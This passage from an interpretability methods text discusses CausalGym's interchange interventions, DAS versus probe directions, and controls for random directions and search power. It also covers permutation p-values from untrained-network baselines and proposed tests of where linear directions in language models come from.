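Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to interventions. Their 29 grammatical tasks use pairs of sentences such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which call for "is" and "are". For a direction a of length one, they replace only the part of the first sentence's state h₁ that lies along a:

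h₁ + ((h₂ − h₁)·a) a,

where h₂ is the state from the second sentence. The score is the change in the log-odds of the two verbs. They compared several ways of choosing a, including a linear probe's weights, the difference between the average states of the two classes, and a random vector. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Sutter and colleagues extended, trains a directly to make the swap work.

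In Pythia-6.9B, DAS changed the log-odds by 9.95 on average, compared with 3.42 for the probe's direction and 0.01 for a random vector. But DAS can also make a model follow an arbitrary pairing of inputs and outputs, so Arora and colleagues adjusted each method's score for its performance on such a pairing. After the adjustment, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe scored 3.79. The probe also scored higher in the five other models with at least 160 million parameters.

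The random vector controls for the choice of direction, and the arbitrary pairing controls for the power of the search. Neither measures what the same search would find in an untrained network. A researcher should therefore repeat the whole procedure, including choosing the layer and fitting the map, on several randomly initialized copies of the network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this into a significance test. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish because the researchers deliberately left out a statistical correction. If a researcher applies the method to B random networks, and K of them score at least as high as the trained network, the p-value is

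p = (K + 1) / (B + 1).

With one random network, the p-value cannot be lower than 0.5, however large the gap. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks. The same limits apply to probes, and most of the untrained baselines in the earlier sections use one or two random networks. A large and consistent gap is still persuasive, but a small one needs many more seeds.

A well-controlled intervention shows that a trained network uses a direction, but not why the direction exists. The directions in CausalGym's Pythia models could come from the softmax, the linear interfaces or the statistics of the text. To find the source with interventions, a researcher would have to run the same test on networks that differ in one factor of training, for example by comparing a softmax model with the model that uses squared scores instead. The test would also have to add the same vector at a middle layer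 in many contexts and compare the shifts in log-odds. The softmax account predicts equal shifts at the last layer. Equal shifts at layer 12 would be evidence that the account extends to earlier layers, which its theorems don't cover.
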